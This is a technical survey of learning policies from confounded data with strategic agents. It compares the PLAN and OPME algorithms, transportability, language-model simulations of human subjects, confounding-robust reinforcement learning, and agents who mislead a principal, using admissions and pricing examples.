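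Nobody in the source scored 4. The ratio is finite only because the university assumes that the reward is a linear function of the score, which lets it extend the line from 2 to 4. If it allowed any function of the score, a candidate function could be exactly right at −1, 0, 1 and 2 but very wrong at 4. Its error in the source would be zero, so the ratio would be infinite. The university could not learn from any number of source records whether college results keep rising, level off or fall beyond a score of 2.

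States can also fail to overlap. If target applicants accept offers much more readily, the university may run out of places by the third round, a state it has never been in before.

Hu and colleagues' coefficient can be low even when a well-known condition for moving predictive models between datasets fails. That condition requires every set of cases that occurs in the target to be reasonably common in the source. In the example, a score of 4 violates the condition, but the coefficient is only 5.8. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' claim that the two are the same up to constants. Yu and colleagues more accurately describe a similar condition as sufficient. A low coefficient may therefore reflect a strong assumption about the shape of R∗ more than any real similarity between the populations.

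### When the average noise changes

The noise averages zero among source agents by convention, but the principal can't also impose that convention on the target. Suppose k = 1 in the target but 90% of applicants come from drilling schools. Then t averages 0.8, and the noise, −2t, averages −1.6.

Hu and colleagues argue that this does no harm. The noise doesn't depend on the action, so a change in its average adds the same amount to the reward of every action and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, the average score is 0.8 when the university ignores the test and 1.8 when it counts the test, so the corrected model predicts those two results. The true averages are −0.8 and 0.2. Both predictions are 1.6 too high, but counting the test is better by 1 point in both the predictions and the true averages.

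The level of the reward still matters for some decisions. For example, a university that needed an average result of at least 1 to make recruiting in the region worthwhile would wrongly decide to recruit there.

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the average of f(t), the type's direct effect on the reward, to the aggregated reward. This gives the correct level, but the principal must know f(t) for the target population, and the feedback by definition doesn't capture this effect. If the principal only wants to choose between policies, it doesn't need f(t), by the argument of Hu and colleagues.

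Their argument fails if the effect of the type depends on the action. Suppose that whenever the university counts the test, it also uses the scores to place students in courses. Drilled students get courses that are too hard for them and lose two points, while undrilled students get easy ones and gain two. When the university ignores the test, background has no effect. The noise is now −2ta. The two types are equally common in the source, so the noise still averages to zero there under each rule. The moment equation therefore holds, and the university correctly learns that R∗ = e.

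In the target, with k = 1 and an average t of 0.8, the true average result is

a + 0.8 − 1.6a = 0.8 − 0.6a

Ignoring the test gives 0.8 points per applicant, and counting it gives 0.2. The corrected model predicts 0.8 for ignoring the test but 1.8 for counting it, so the university counts the test and loses 0.6 points per applicant.

Both papers exclude this case by assuming that the noise depends only on the type and on chance. The university can partly check this assumption in its source data. If it holds, the gap between actual and predicted results, r − R∗, should have the same distribution under every rule. Here the gap is always 0 when the test doesn't count and either +2 or −2 when it does, so the university can see that the assumption fails. But the check would miss noise that is −2t under one rule and +2t under the other.

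### When types affect the next state

The offset argument doesn't extend to transitions. Suppose a camera shop has two lenses in stock. Promoting lenses today earns an extra 0.4 and uses up one lens. Tomorrow a regular client will come in and bring a profit of 1 if the shop still has a lens. In the source population, the shop has one lens left if it runs the promotion and two if it doesn't, so it can serve the client either way and should run the promotion.

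Suppose each customer in the target population also takes a lens as an accessory, whatever the shop does, and the shop's sales feedback covers only main purchases. The shop would have no lenses left after a promotion and one left without it. The promotion would earn the shop 0.4 but cost it 1. The extra purchases reverse the best choice even though they lower the stock by the same amount under both actions.

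An equal shift does harm here because the last lens in stock is worth much more than the others. If every lens were worth the same, the shift would be harmless. The extra value of the last lens also means that a type effect that averages to zero can matter. If half the target's customers took an extra lens and the other half returned one, a promotion would leave the shop without a lens half the time. The promotion would earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 on average, compared with 1 without it.

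Hu and colleagues' aggregated transitions omit any effect of the agent's type beyond the feedback, so they would be wrong in both cases. Yu and colleagues include this effect and assume that the principal knows it for the target population. The shop could then plan correctly only if it knew how many lenses the new customers take as accessories.

### Transportability

Research on causality has a general theory of when results from one population apply to another, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call transportability. Their example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can estimate its average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

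The right method is less clear if the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers' skills differ from those of people in Los Angeles. If the two populations are the same age but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the original result applies unchanged. If the populations differ in age, and age changes how people react to the treatment, it does not apply unchanged. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why the skills differ. Pearl and Bareinboim express this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations.

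One of their formulas looks much like the aggregated model. A drug x affects a biomarker z, both affect a disease y, and the biomarker responds differently to the drug in the new population. The drug's effect there is

Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P_target(z | x)

where the sum runs over levels of the biomarker and do(x) means that an experimenter sets x. The biomarker plays the part of the feedback. But Pearl and Bareinboim derive the formula on the assumption that the populations differ only in how people respond to the drug, and not in some unobserved confounder. They also need people with the same treatment and biomarker to have the same outcomes in both populations.

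Applicants don't meet this condition. In the reweighting example, those who scored 2 when the test counted had an average result of 0 in the source and 2 in the target. The formula would amount to reweighting by score and give the same wrong answer.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula for any selection diagram that has one. The university's diagram has none as long as the university sees no college results from the target. The true function e and the misleading function 2a − e fit the source data equally well and are compatible with the same scores in the target. But when k = 3, e implies an average result of 3a in the target, while 2a − e implies −a.

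The university can transfer its knowledge only because it knows that its rule has no direct effect on results and assumes that the type's effect on the reward is additive. Together, these premises go beyond what a diagram can express or the data can show. Pearl and Bareinboim anticipate such cases when they describe their criteria as a worst case and say that additive models can permit transfers that the criteria do not.

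### From simulated subjects to people

Hu and colleagues suggest an application in which subjects simulated by large language models are the source population and people are the target. Researchers and companies use these models as cheap stand-ins for people in experiments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique of the practice, explains that a researcher gives the model a description of a person, a stimulus such as a short scenario, and the questions a participant would answer. Hu and colleagues regard the models as fully rational and people as sometimes irrational, so they think an experimenter should combine the simulated data with what is known about people.

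The principal must already know how the target responds to each action, but in most experiments on people, this response is what the researcher wants to find out. The simulation could still supply R∗, the link between how people respond and the outcome that matters, but only if that link is the same for language models as for people.

The best evidence on this point comes from Li and Ji (2026), *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, which had three models simulate the participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions (messages and exercises) on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking environmental action. Among the simulated ones, the correlation was 0.39 with a basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that made the model reason through a psychological theory.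 The correlation across interventions between their effects on belief and their effects on action is closer to what an instrument measures. It was −0.03 in people and 0.82 in the simulation with the theory prompt. A company that relied on these simulations would greatly overestimate how much a change in belief leads to action.

Li and Ji also found that a realistic-looking simulation can misestimate the effects of interventions. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger than those of ordinary regressions, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large. When the researchers chose the prompt that best matched people in the control group, the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A researcher who chooses a simulation by how well it fits passive observations of the target can therefore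 choose the wrong one.

Simulations do better at predicting the direction of an effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For individual decisions, the simulation agreed with the human data on which treatments had a significant effect and in which direction. For group decisions, the estimated effects had the same sign in five of six comparisons. One experiment described the same choice in terms of either lives lost or lives saved, and the simulated subjects, like the real ones, took more risks when they read about losses. A fully rational agent would not do this, so Hu and colleagues' contrast between models and people is too simple.

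*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. Several effects had the right direction, but their size varied from model to model. The direction is enough for the principal to choose between two actions that cost the same, but if one costs more, the principal also needs the size.

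Zhu and colleagues distinguish between whether the simulated sample resembles the human one and whether a treatment affects a given person in the same way in both, which is roughly the distinction between types and responses. The simulation did not reproduce differences in how people responded. In 91 of 108 comparisons of how a treatment's effect varied with a personal characteristic, neither the people nor the simulation showed a significant pattern. Six patterns appeared only in people and 11 only in the simulation. Correcting the mix of types would be hard with such data, because the simulated types don't respond like the people they represent. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

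Another approach is to collect some human data and use them to correct the simulation. Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this with trying to make simulated subjects interchangeable with human ones through better prompts or further training. They argue that, under explicit assumptions, statistical correction can give valid and more precise estimates at lower cost. But it requires outcomes from the target population, which the principal in the strategic model doesn't have.

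Zhu and colleagues gained little accuracy by adding simulated data to human data. With a quarter of the human responses, adding the simulation reduced the average error in the estimated effects from 0.086 to 0.085. They also drew human samples that over-represented some kinds of people, and used the simulation to adjust for the difference from the full population. The adjustment reduced the error in 41% of 120,000 trials, but made the estimates worse on average.

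## Choosing a policy from past data or by live interaction

Many reward and transition functions fit a finite set of records about equally well, and the best policy may differ between them. Planning with only the best-fitting model is risky because the policy that looks best is often one whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose a company has recommended one product 10,000 times and 99 others 10 times each. The first earns 1 per recommendation on average, the others earn 0.5, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for each rare product has a standard error of about 0.32, so the highest of the 99 estimates will be around 1.3. If the company chose the product with the highest estimate, it would replace its best product with one that earns half as much. If it first subtracted three standard errors from each estimate, the common product would score 0.97 and the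 highest-scoring rare one about 0.34.

This cautious approach is called pessimism, and it suits a principal who can't collect more data. A principal who can still experiment has reason to use the opposite approach, optimism, and give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt, because trying them reveals their value. Yu and colleagues use pessimism for recorded data, and Hu and colleagues use optimism for live interaction.

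### Pessimism with recorded data

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues is PLAN, short for "pessimistic policy learning with algorithmic instruments". It has four steps.

1. Compute the min-max loss of every candidate reward function, and keep all those whose loss is within a set margin of the lowest. Do the same for the transition functions.
2. Combine the surviving functions with what the principal knows about the target population, which gives a set of aggregated models.
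3. For each policy, find the surviving model under which it earns the least.
4. Choose the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

The margin shrinks as records accumulate, but slowly enough that the true functions survive with high probability.

In the admissions example, suppose the target applicants respond three times as strongly as the source applicants (k = 3), so counting the test raises their average score from 0 to 3. The university now also loses 2.5 points per applicant by counting it. The university knows that a score of 0 goes with an average college result of 0, and its records are consistent with slopes between 0.7 and 1.5, while the true slope is 1.

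| Rule | Value at slope 0.7 | True value | Value at slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count the test | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

PLAN compares the worst cases, 0 for ignoring the test and −0.4 for counting it, and selects the first. This caution loses the university half a point per applicant. Once the university has enough records to rule out slopes below 0.83, the worst case for counting the test becomes positive and PLAN switches to counting it, the better rule.

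### Why only the best policy needs good coverage

Let J(π) be the true value of policy π in the target population and Ĵ(π) its worst-case value. Let π∗ be the best policy and π̂ the one PLAN chooses. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π∗) − J(π̂) = [J(π∗) − Ĵ(π∗)] + [Ĵ(π∗) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all policies. The last one can't be positive either as long as the true model is among the survivors, because a minimum over a set that includes the truth is never above the truth. This leaves

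J(π∗) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π∗) − Ĵ(π∗)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the actual loss is 0.5.

The only policy on the right side of the bound is the best one, π∗. Two models give a policy different values only to the extent that they differ on the states, actions and feedback the policy leads to. The records therefore have to cover what π∗ would do in the target, but can be sparse elsewhere. The company with 100 products needs good data on its best product, but 10 records are enough for each of the others. If it has recommended the best product only 10 times, the bound is weak and PLAN may well fail to find that product.

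To turn this into a rate, Yu and colleagues bound the error of a surviving candidate. Its average error under π∗ in the target is at most the square root of its mean squared error there. The transfer coefficient bounds that mean squared error in terms of the squared error in the records, and the ill-posedness measure bounds the squared error in the records in terms of the projected error, which is small for every surviving candidate.

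The ill-posedness measure requires the data to contain an instrument, which ordinary pessimistic methods don't need. Without confounding, the records of an expert who always acted optimally are ideal because they cover the best policy perfectly, but in the strategic MDP such records may contain no instrument.

Suppose the university always counted the test in the source population, where k = 1, and leave aside the cost. The average score and the average result were both 1, so every line c + m·e with c + m = 1 fits the records. In the target, counting the test gives an average score of 3 and an average result of c + 3m = 1 + 2m. If the university considers slopes from −2 to 2, the worst case is −3. Ignoring the test gives an average score of 0 and an average result of c = 1 − m, with a worst case of −1. PLAN can also count the test for a randomly chosen third of the applicants, which gives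 an average score of 1. Every line that fits the records predicts an average result of 1 at that score, so PLAN selects this mixture, although counting the test for everyone would have given 3.

### The bound for PLAN

The main theorem of Yu and colleagues says that, with high probability, the loss is at most a constant times

C × Σ [ τ_r · L · δ_r + H · τ_G · √D · L · δ_G ]

where the sum runs over the H steps of an episode. The first term inside the brackets comes from the reward function and the second from the transitions.

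| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Square root of the transfer coefficient, for the best policy in the target |
| τ_r, τ_G | Square roots of the ill-posedness ratios for rewards and transitions |
| H | Number of steps, since an error about the next state can affect the rewards of all later steps |
| D | Number of components in the state, such as the number of products in stock |
| L | Largest value the functions can take, plus an allowance for noise |
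| δ_r, δ_G | Statistical error, which shrinks as the number of episodes n grows |

The statistical error depends mostly on a quantity called the critical radius. If the noise in the records were replaced with coin tosses, a rich class of functions would be more likely than a small one to contain some that matched the tosses well by chance. The critical radius is roughly the size of error at which these chance matches become as large as the signal the error would leave in the data, so the principal can't reliably detect smaller errors.

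For linear functions, the critical radius is about √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the larger of two numbers: the features that describe state, action and feedback, and those that describe state and action alone. If all steps are alike, the number of episodes needed for a loss of ε is then proportional to

H⁴ · D · d · τ² · C² / ε²

Halving the loss takes four times as many episodes. Since τ² and C² are the ratios from the two previous sections, doubling either ratio doubles the number of episodes. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same loss by 16. But the total reward at stake also doubles, so keeping the loss to the same share of that reward takes only four times as many episodes.

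In the special case where admissions has a single step and no changing state, the loss shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of measures on the application.

Yu and colleagues also apply PLAN to a principal that acts twice with each agent. A firm publishes a stock forecast, its clients trade in response, and the firm sees the trades and takes a second action to profit from them. The reward depends on the trades and the second action, and the forecast is the instrument for both, so the forecasts have to vary a good deal. If the reward is a weighted sum of the trades and the second action plus a constant, the firm has three unknowns to estimate and needs records with at least three different forecasts. It would need fewer if its second actions had been partly random, because it could compare different second actions after the same trades.

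### Optimism during live interaction

Hu and colleagues' algorithm is OPME (Optimistic Planning with Minimax Estimation). The principal starts with a uniformly random policy and repeats the following steps.

1. Play the current policy for one episode with agents from the source population, and add the results to the records.
2. Compute the min-max loss of every candidate over all episodes so far, and keep the candidates whose loss is below a fixed level.
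3. Build the aggregated model of the target population for each surviving pair of reward and transition functions.
4. Find the model and policy with the highest value, and play that policy in the next episode.

At the end the principal picks one of the policies it has played at random, so the guarantee concerns their average quality.

With the numbers in the table above, OPME would use the value of 2 and count the test. The argument resembles the one for pessimism. As long as the true model remains in the set, the highest value in the set is at least the true value of the best policy. The loss in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the chosen model overestimates the value of the chosen policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the principal discovers such an overestimate by playing the policy, and discards the model if the results fall short of the model's prediction. If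 the results match the prediction, the policy was a good choice.

Here the principal tries each policy on source agents but chooses it for the target. A university using OPME would apply whichever rule looked best for applicants abroad to its local applicants, even if the rule served them badly. The theory measures only the loss the policies would have caused in the target, not the loss they cause in the source.

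PLAN decides which candidates to keep by comparing each one's loss with the lowest loss, while OPME compares it with a fixed level. Hu and colleagues point out that OPME's rule simplifies the proof and needs fewer assumptions about the class of f. But if no candidate is exactly right, each one's total loss keeps growing until it passes the level, and OPME's set ends up empty. PLAN's set always contains at least the best-fitting candidate.

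### Learning from data that earlier results have shaped

A principal that changes its policy as it learns can't treat its records as independent draws. Suppose a company tries out a product that is equally likely to gain or lose 1 on each sale. It drops the product if the first sale loses money, and otherwise makes one more sale. Its average profit per sale is −1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. The expected value of this average is −0.25, although the product breaks even on average, because the company stops after a loss and continues after a gain.

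The company's total profit has no such bias. It is −1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0. Each sale has an expected profit of zero given everything that happened before it, so the expected total is also zero, whatever rule the company uses for stopping. Such a sum is called a martingale. Its terms may depend on earlier ones, as long as each has an expected value of zero given those before it.

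Hu and colleagues write the min-max loss as a sum over episodes to make use of this. For the true reward function, the loss is the maximum over f of

Σ f(s, a) × noise − ½ Σ f(s, a)²

The first sum is a martingale, so Freedman's inequality bounds it. The bound depends on how much the terms have varied, so it is small when f is small. As f grows, the bound grows in proportion to f, while the penalty grows with the square of f and soon outweighs it. The maximum therefore stays below about 28B² times a logarithm, where B is the largest value the functions can take. The number of episodes affects this limit only through the logarithm.

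If a wrong function violates the moment equation under the policies played, its loss grows steadily with the number of episodes. After n episodes, the remaining functions' average projected error is at most on the order of B²/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The Eluder dimension and the number of episodes

A surviving model is accurate on average for the policies the principal has already played, but it may be wrong about the next one. The Eluder dimension measures how often this can happen. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, for each situation, some function in the class has a small total error on all the earlier situations and a large error on the new one. Hu and colleagues use a version in which the situations are the distributions of states, actions and feedback that different policies produce.

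In the admissions example, the candidate functions are straight lines. A line that is right at two different average scores is right at all of them, so the dimension is about 2. If the university allowed a separate value for each of 1,000 possible scores, a function that was right at 999 of them could still be wrong at the last, and the dimension would be about 1,000. For linear functions of d features, the dimension is on the order of d.

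Hu and colleagues then add up the losses over n episodes, a total known as the regret. In each episode, the ill-posedness measure τ and the transfer coefficient C (both now the ratios themselves, without square roots) turn the limit on the projected error into a limit on the error in the target. A lemma about the Eluder dimension d says that if each new model's squared errors on earlier policies sum to at most S, its errors on the policies as they come up sum to at most about √(d·S·n). The regret is therefore at most on the order of

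Σ B · √(d · τ · C · log(N/p) · n)

where the sum runs over steps, N is the number of combinations of candidate functions and p is the allowed probability of failure. Dividing by n gives the average loss per episode, which shrinks like 1/√n. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the number of episodes. The theorem states it as

n ≈ Σ B² · d · τ · C · log(N/p) / ε²

Making the loss ten times smaller takes 100 times as many episodes. Doubling τ, C or d doubles the number of episodes. The number of candidate combinations, N, has little effect because the number of episodes depends only on its logarithm, and going from a thousand combinations to a million only doubles log N. For infinite classes, N becomes the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely.

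The stated theorem is slightly too favourable. Solving the regret bound for n requires squaring a sum over H steps, but the theorem uses the sum of the squares. When the H terms are equal, the square of the sum is H times the sum of the squares. For a company that plans over 12 months, one of the examples in Hu and colleagues, the proof therefore supports the guarantee only with 12 times as many episodes as the theorem states. The dependence on ε, τ and C is unaffected.

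### What "tight" means

Hu and colleagues call their sample complexity tight, citing a 2021 result by Domingues and colleagues that any method needs on the order of log(1/p)/ε² episodes, even when nothing confounds the data. The 1/ε² arises because telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by ε takes about that many noisy observations. OPME matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε, up to logarithms. But the lower bound doesn't contain τ or C, and in this form it also omits the Eluder dimension and the number of steps. A better algorithm might therefore need far fewer episodes than OPME on a hard problem without violating the bound. Hu and colleagues leave to future work how a lower bound should depend on these quantities.

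Their separate argument that τ is unavoidable relies on econometric lower bounds for identifying the functions R∗ and P∗, but a principal who only wants a good policy may not need to identify them.

In the admissions example, suppose the university has a model with a projected squared error of 0.01. If the target population is the same as the source, the model's estimate of the gain from counting the test is off by at most 0.2. This is true whether applicants respond normally (k = 1) or hardly at all (k = 0.1), although τ is 5 in the first case and 401 in the second. The projected error measures how well the model predicts the average result under each rule, which is all the university needs to choose between the rules.

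If the target applicants instead respond with k = 3, the error in the estimated gain can reach 0.6 when k was 1 in the source, and 6 when it was 0.1. The bound's dependence on τ therefore seems justified when the principal wants to apply its policy to people who respond differently. Otherwise, the bound can require about 80 times as much data as in the easy case for no benefit.

### How optimism can stop exploring

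A principal that always takes the same action in the same state has no instrument, which makes τ infinite. Optimism doesn't always keep the principal's actions varied enough to avoid this.

Suppose counting the test subtracts 3.5 points per applicant, with k = 1 in the source and k = 3 in the target. In the target, counting the test gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the university should ignore it, which gives 0. The university knows the deduction but not the reward function, and considers every line c + m·e with c and m between −10 and 10 as a candidate.

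OPME begins by counting the test, because some of these lines predict very large gains from doing so. The source applicants then have an average score of 1 and an average result of 1 before the cost, so the university learns that c + m = 1. The line with c = −9 and m = 10 satisfies this equation, and it predicts −9 + 30 − 3.5 = 17.5 for counting the test in the target. The most optimistic prediction for ignoring the test is only 10, the top of the range for c. The university therefore counts the test again, learns the same equation, and repeats this forever. If it ignored the test for a while, it would find out that c is 0, not −9. Even if it happened to ignore the test in the random first episode, one record is far too little to rule the line out.

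The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee when τ is infinite. But it shows that the usual argument for optimism fails when the principal interacts with one population but plans for another. Counting the test with source applicants reveals how well the rule works for them, which the misleading line predicts correctly. Tossing a coin in a fixed share of episodes would solve this problem too.

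### Computation and testing

Both algorithms use data efficiently, but they may take a lot of computing time. PLAN has to find the best policy against the worst surviving model, and checking whether a model survives requires a further maximisation over f. OPME has to solve a similar problem after every episode. If a reward function has 10 coefficients and the principal tries 10 values for each, there are 10 billion candidates. The bounds in the theorems depend on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 23, but planning separately for each candidate would take a great deal of computation. Hu and colleagues give no practical procedure for the search.

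They also report no experiments with OPME, and the main text of Yu and colleagues' paper reports none with PLAN. Harris and colleagues simulated only a single-step linear problem, without pessimism or optimism. It is therefore unclear how well either algorithm would do with a realistic number of records, or with function classes that are slightly wrong.

### Planning without a valid instrument

PLAN's max-min rule can still help when the principal doubts its instrument. Suppose the university suspects that counting the test directly changes college results by some amount δ, and is confident only that δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With k = 1, its source data show that the value of a point plus the direct effect equals 1. In a target with k = 3, counting the test would then raise results by 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ, which lies between 2 and 4, and more data would not narrow this range. The university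 can safely count the test if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 2 points.

Sometimes the principal can't rely on its past actions at all, because whoever took them knew things that the records don't contain. An admissions officer, for example, may have recognised the schools that drill their pupils. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies this problem for a learner that watches a better-informed demonstrator. The hidden variable affects both the demonstrator's actions and the results, so the actions fail the independence condition. No agent manipulates feedback in this setting.

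Their method assumes the worst about whatever the demonstrator didn't do. Suppose the demonstrator chose action a in a share p of its visits to state s. On those visits the learner can see what a led to. On the others it can't know what a would have led to, because the demonstrator may have avoided it for a good reason. The method fills the gap with the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state:

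Q(s, a) = p × (average reward after a + average value of the next state) + (1 − p) × (lowest reward + value of the worst state)

with a discount on the values of later states. The true value of the action under the best later choices is never below this Q. The learner picks the action for which Q is highest.

The guarantee can be weak. In an earlier variation of the admissions example, the university counted the test for 75% of the drilled applicants and 25% of the others. It used each rule half the time, and the average result was 0.5 under both. Results always lie between −1 and 2, so the worst case for either rule is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25, and the best case is 1.25. The two rules have identical bounds even though counting the test is actually better by one point.

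With one step and two actions, worst-case bounds of this kind can never prove that one action is better than the other, whatever the numbers, because each action's unseen outcomes could always make up the difference. The learner therefore chooses the action with the better guarantee, which favours whatever the demonstrator did often and with good results.

### Twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden

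Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 Atari video games. The demonstrator was a strong, trained player that saw the whole screen. The learner saw the screen with some areas masked, which the researchers chose by checking which areas influenced the demonstrator. In the table-tennis game Pong, they hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tended to aim for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. Shots to the centre therefore look much better than they are to a learner that can't see the opponent.

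The baselines were three versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns the value of each action. One learned from the demonstrator's games, another did so with a form of memory, and the third played the masked games itself. Each learner had a million steps of experience per game, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score.

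| Learner | Mean score over 12 games |
|---|---|
| Worst-case method | 1.04 |
| DQN playing the masked games itself | 0.13 |
| DQN learning from the demonstrator | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory, learning from the demonstrator | 0.09 |

The worst-case method outscored the demonstrator in seven games, even with less of the screen visible. Li and colleagues suspect that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant details of the screen, so masking them helped. In Pong, the method scored 21.0 to the demonstrator's 20.8, while all three DQNs lost almost every point. The method learned to place the ball in the corners, where the built-in opponent couldn't reach it. In Breakout, it scored 131 to the demonstrator's 219.

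The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of baselines. The DQN that played the masked games itself usually began to improve after about three million steps, so stopping at one million made it look worse than it is. The DQNs that learned from the demonstrator also had a handicap unrelated to hidden variables. A demonstrator rarely makes bad moves, so its records contain little evidence that they are bad, and an ordinary DQN tends to overrate them. The worst-case method gives rare actions a low value by design, which would help even if nothing were hidden. None of the three baselines was a pessimistic method that ignores confounding, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from handling confounding.

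### Using confounded data to guide later learning

A principal that can still experiment can use unreliable records with less risk. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use them to give a learner hints through reward shaping, which adds an extra reward for moving to a promising state. The extra reward is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ(s) measures how promising state s is, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Bad hints can slow the learner down, but extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best.

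They use an upper limit on each state's value as φ and estimate it from the confounded records. The calculation follows the one for Atari but assumes the best possible outcomes instead of the worst. They approximate it with neural networks because an exact calculation isn't feasible for robots whose movements vary continuously. The result may not be a true upper limit, but the hints are still harmless in the sense above.

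The experiments used six simulated tasks, four in which a robot walks, runs or hops and two in which a robotic hand opens a door or moves a ball. Juliani and colleagues created 18 versions of these tasks by hiding one or more sensor readings from the learner. The records came from controllers that had all the readings. The learner was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. The next table gives each method's best score relative to SAC without hints. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few extreme results can't dominate it.

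| Method | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without hints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hints from the upper limit | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Hints from conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Hints from T-REX | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.88 |

Conservative Q-learning is a pessimistic method for recorded data, and T-REX infers a reward function from demonstrations. Both ignore confounding, and the hints from each did more harm than good on average. This is better evidence than the Atari scores that confounding itself causes problems, since conservative Q-learning is already pessimistic.

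The causal hints typically bring modest gains, which vary a lot between tasks. When the hopping robot couldn't sense the angle of its thigh joint, the hints raised its score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with all its sensors. When it lost four angle readings, the hints left its score at about 300. In one version of the four-legged task, the hints lowered the score from 3,750 to 2,963. Scores often differed by 1,000 points or more between runs, and each figure averages only five runs.

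SAC with memory had the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few tasks. In one version of the running task it scored 7,957, while every method without memory scored about 2,000. A robot can often estimate a hidden variable, such as a missing reading, from its recent movements. A principal who meets a new agent at every step can't estimate that agent's type this way, because the previous agents' behaviour contains no information about it.

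## Agents who plan ahead or misreport their type

A principal who keeps meeting the same agent can use the agent's past behaviour to estimate their type. An agent who expects this may accept a worse payoff today to mislead the principal. The strategic MDP avoids this problem because its agents are myopic and each step has a new type. If the same agent returns with the same type, the principal's actions can stop being a valid instrument even when the agent is honest.

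### A customer who holds out for a lower price

Suppose a shop wants to find out how much a regular customer would pay for something they need every month. It charges 5 in the first month. If the customer buys, the shop concludes that the price was too low and charges 7 in the second month. If the customer doesn't buy, it charges 3.

The customer values the item at 8 each month and multiplies next month's payoff by a discount factor γ. Buying in both months is worth (8 − 5) + γ(8 − 7) = 3 + γ. Refusing in the first month and buying in the second is worth γ(8 − 3) = 5γ, which is more if γ is above 3/4. With γ = 0.9, for example, refusing first is worth 4.5 and buying twice is worth 3.9.

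A myopic customer would pay the shop 12 in total. The patient one pays 3, and the shop concludes that the item is worth less than 5 to them. If the shop had committed to charging 5 in both months whatever the customer did, it would have earned 10.

### When the type stays the same

Suppose the university from the running example tests its students at the start of two terms, and each time decides whether the test counts towards a scholarship. Students are myopic and keep the same type t in both terms. As before, the score is e = a + t and the term's result is r = e − 2t. A coin toss decides whether the test counts in the first term, so drilled students score 1 or 2 and the others score −1 or 0. In the second term, the university counts the test only for students who scored at least 1 in the first.

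Those are exactly the drilled students, who score 2 in the second term and get a result of 0, while the others score −1 and get a result of 1. The ratio is therefore (0 − 1)/(2 + 1) = −1/3, although the true effect is still 1. The independence condition fails because the university's second action depends on the first score, which depends on the type.

The earlier remedy for a rule that depends on the type also works here. The university leaves part of the second decision to chance and compares only students with the same first-term record. The average noise among these students isn't zero, but it is the same whether or not the test counts, so it cancels out. For example, drilled students have a score of 1 and a result of −1 when the test doesn't count, and a score of 2 and a result of 0 when it does. Both rise by 1, which gives the correct ratio of 1.

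Deciding by chance alone would also remove any reason to mislead the university, since the first score would no longer matter. But then the university would never act on what it learned.

### Waiting before using the data

A principal can also delay acting on what it learns. In the shop example, a refusal costs the customer 3 today. Suppose it permanently lowers the price from 7 to 3, starting in the k-th month after the refusal. The customer then gains 4γ^k/(1 − γ). This gain falls below 3 once the shop waits 25 months if γ = 0.9, or 487 months if γ = 0.99.

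Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this idea into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything that happens from D rounds ahead is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to the agent today. To make sure that the agent never gives up more than ε in the current round, the principal can wait

D = (1/(1 − γ)) × log( 1/((1 − γ)ε) )

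rounds before it uses each response. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds.

The agent's responses may still be slightly off, so the principal's learning method has to tolerate small errors. For example, a seller may be searching for a buyer's fixed value between 0 and 1. If the buyer refuses a price of 0.5, an ordinary binary search would rule out every value above 0.5. Haghtalab and colleagues' version rules out only values above 0.75, and it reduces this margin as the search narrows. While waiting, the seller charges a price low enough for the buyer to accept.

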